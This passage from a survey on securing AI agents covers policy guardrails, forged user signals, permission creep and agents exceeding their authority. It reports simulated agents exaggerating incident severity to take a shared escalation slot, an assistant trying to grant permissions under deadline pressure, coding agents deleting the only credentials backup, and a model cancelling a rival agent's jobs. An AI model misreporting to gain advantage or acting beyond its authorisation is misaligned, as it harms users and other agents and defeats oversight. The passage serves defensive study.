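They also proved that some violations can't appear in any single run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The user is free on Monday and Tuesday afternoons. The assistant offers Monday if the user's other appointments are all ordinary meetings, and Tuesday if one of them is a confidential interview. Both offers are accurate and permitted, but someone who knew the pattern could infer the interview from an offer of Tuesday.

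The rule that forbids this compares two runs, $t$ and $t'$:

$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t') \;\land\; D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

Here $\mathrm{low}$ is the request and other ordinary inputs, $\mathrm{hi}$ is the private calendar, and $D$ picks out the part of the calendar that the answer may depend on. The last term, $\alpha(\mathrm{obs})$, is the part of the answer that the policy covers. In words, if the request and the free times are the same, the assistant must offer the same slots.

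A single run always satisfies this rule because there is no second run to compare it with. A guard that checks one run at a time must therefore either miss every violation or sometimes block a harmless answer. Comparing runs can expose the dependence, but a model that samples its output may give different answers by chance, so the guard would need many runs, and the result would still be uncertain. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

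In this example, a calendar tool that returns only free and busy times would solve the problem, since the answer can't depend on reasons the assistant never sees. Engineers can remove a harmful combination once someone has specified it, but deciding what a purpose permits can take substantial human judgement, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge.

### When permitted content is false

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) simulated two AI agents that each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, and the system gave it to the incident with the higher severity rating. Each agent could set its own incident's rating, so it could get ahead of the other by exaggerating the severity.

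Kanchi tested a fixed rule that confined each agent to its own incident and a second model that reviewed each call. Neither defence blocked the exaggerated ratings. These were rare, with five reported in the defended tests, but one made the other agent miss its deadline. As in the value attack from the formal account, the agent wrote to a permitted place, but what it wrote was harmful. A gate could check the rating against other evidence, but that evidence would have to come from a source other than the agent.

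A trusted source can also be wrong. A company's supplier registry may contain an outdated account number, or an attacker may have taken over the registry. Louck considers a fully compromised trusted tool the main remaining risk to origin-bound memory, because the tool's output is still labeled as trusted. Requiring two independent sources, such as the registry and a confirmation from the bank, limits what an attacker who controls only one of them can do.

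However, Louck's published algorithm requires the second source only for values that came from untrusted memory. If a compromised registry supplies the account number directly, the payment goes through. A stricter system could require two sources for every large payment, but it would interrupt the user more often. In Louck's tests, an action with two supporting sources ran automatically when the rule required two, but needed the user's confirmation when the rule required three.

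The signal that the user wants something can also be false. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before running certain built-in tasks but didn't check that a person had clicked, so another browser extension could fake the click and have the assistant read the user's email.

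Better engineering can help a system verify clicks, detect the forged tool calls described earlier, and authenticate tools. But an authentic statement can still be false, even if the system knows the sender's intent, because an honest sender can be mistaken. To check whether the statement is true, the system needs independent evidence, which isn't always available.

### Why permissions tend to grow

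Labels and policies contain mistakes, such as the errors in PACT's automatic labels. People notice an overly strict rule much sooner than an overly permissive one, which can stay in place for years because it doesn't block anyone's work and so nobody complains.

The complaint also creates pressure to fix the problem quickly. An administrator who doesn't understand why the system refused a request may try changes until the error disappears, and granting a broad permission often works. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied such repairs and found that 38.1% introduced a security misconfiguration. *Multiview*, a paper on diagnosing refused requests, warns that people may notice the excess permissions only after an attacker has exploited them.

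Agents' tools accumulate permissions in a similar way. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, developers request more permissions as they add features but don't remove those permissions when they drop the features. A tool that needs one project folder may have access to a user's entire home directory. An attacker who manipulates an agent with several tools gets their combined permissions.

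Labels can become too permissive for the same reason. Suppose a gate keeps blocking payments for genuine invoices because their account numbers come from outside documents. A developer can let the payments through by marking the invoice inbox as trusted, but then anyone who gets a forged invoice into that inbox can choose where the money goes.

More informative error messages can reduce the pressure on administrators to guess. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, argue that modern software often doesn't give administrators enough information to understand why access was refused. In a study with 32 administrators, their improved messages cut the number of insecure fixes from 27 to 1. *Multiview*'s tool tries out configuration changes and proposes several fixes, each granting as little access as possible. It also shows how each fix would affect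 the rest of the system.

These studies involved people managing conventional systems, but a policy gate could likewise report which rule blocked a call and the smallest change that would allow it. That change isn't always safe. If a gate blocks a payment to an unfamiliar account, the smallest change is to add the account to the approved list, which is what an attacker would want. Engineers can keep permissions narrow and find unused ones, but someone still has to decide whether the blocked work was legitimate.

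### When the agent oversteps without an attacker

The access-request assistant described earlier tried to change permissions itself after a tester mentioned an absent owner and a deadline. Origin tracking would not have flagged this, because the user had logged in properly and had supplied the deadline, and no outsider had supplied any text. The model took a step that nobody had authorised, and a record of where its information came from doesn't show that.

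Narrow authority still limits the damage, because it doesn't depend on why the agent made the call. If the application gives the assistant no right to change permissions, it blocks the attempt whether a deadline, a malicious document or the model's own reasoning prompted it. Biometric Update recommends testing this before release by giving the agent a valid user and an urgent deadline, letting it try to grant access, and confirming that the user's permissions haven't changed.

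The problem extends beyond one assistant. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of recent models, described earlier, the rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software. In matched tests, agents exceeded their authority more often under benign pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). A defence that looks only for an attacker's text would miss the failures that arise under benign pressures.

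*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers about 7,500 runs in which four coding agents received harmless requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions rose from 0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the statement of what it could touch from otherwise identical tasks. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while the other three products did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

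How software presents an action can also affect whether an agent takes it. In another of Kanchi's simulations, two agents prepared separate software releases on a shared system. Each could cancel the other's jobs, although its instructions assigned it only its own. In the main experiment, no agent interfered when the software left cancellation off its list of actions, even though the tool remained available. When the software listed the option and stated its benefit, and the agents competed for reward, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across both simulations. The reasons they gave mostly concerned harm and fairness, not the limits of their assignment.

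A gate can enforce those limits without relying on the model's reasons. In the security-incident simulation, the fixed rule stopped all direct interference with the other agent's incident. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other agent missed its deadline in 15 of 40 runs without the rule and in none with it. The rule needs an up-to-date record of which agent has which job. Many companies assign permissions by role instead, because jobs change too often to keep such a record current.

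An agent can still overstep within its assignment. For example, an agent tidying a folder needs permission to delete files there, but neither gating its actions nor tracking the files' origins reveals which files the user wants to keep. As with the vague requests described earlier, that depends on what the user meant. The runtime can make mistakes easier to undo by moving files somewhere the user can recover them instead of deleting them.
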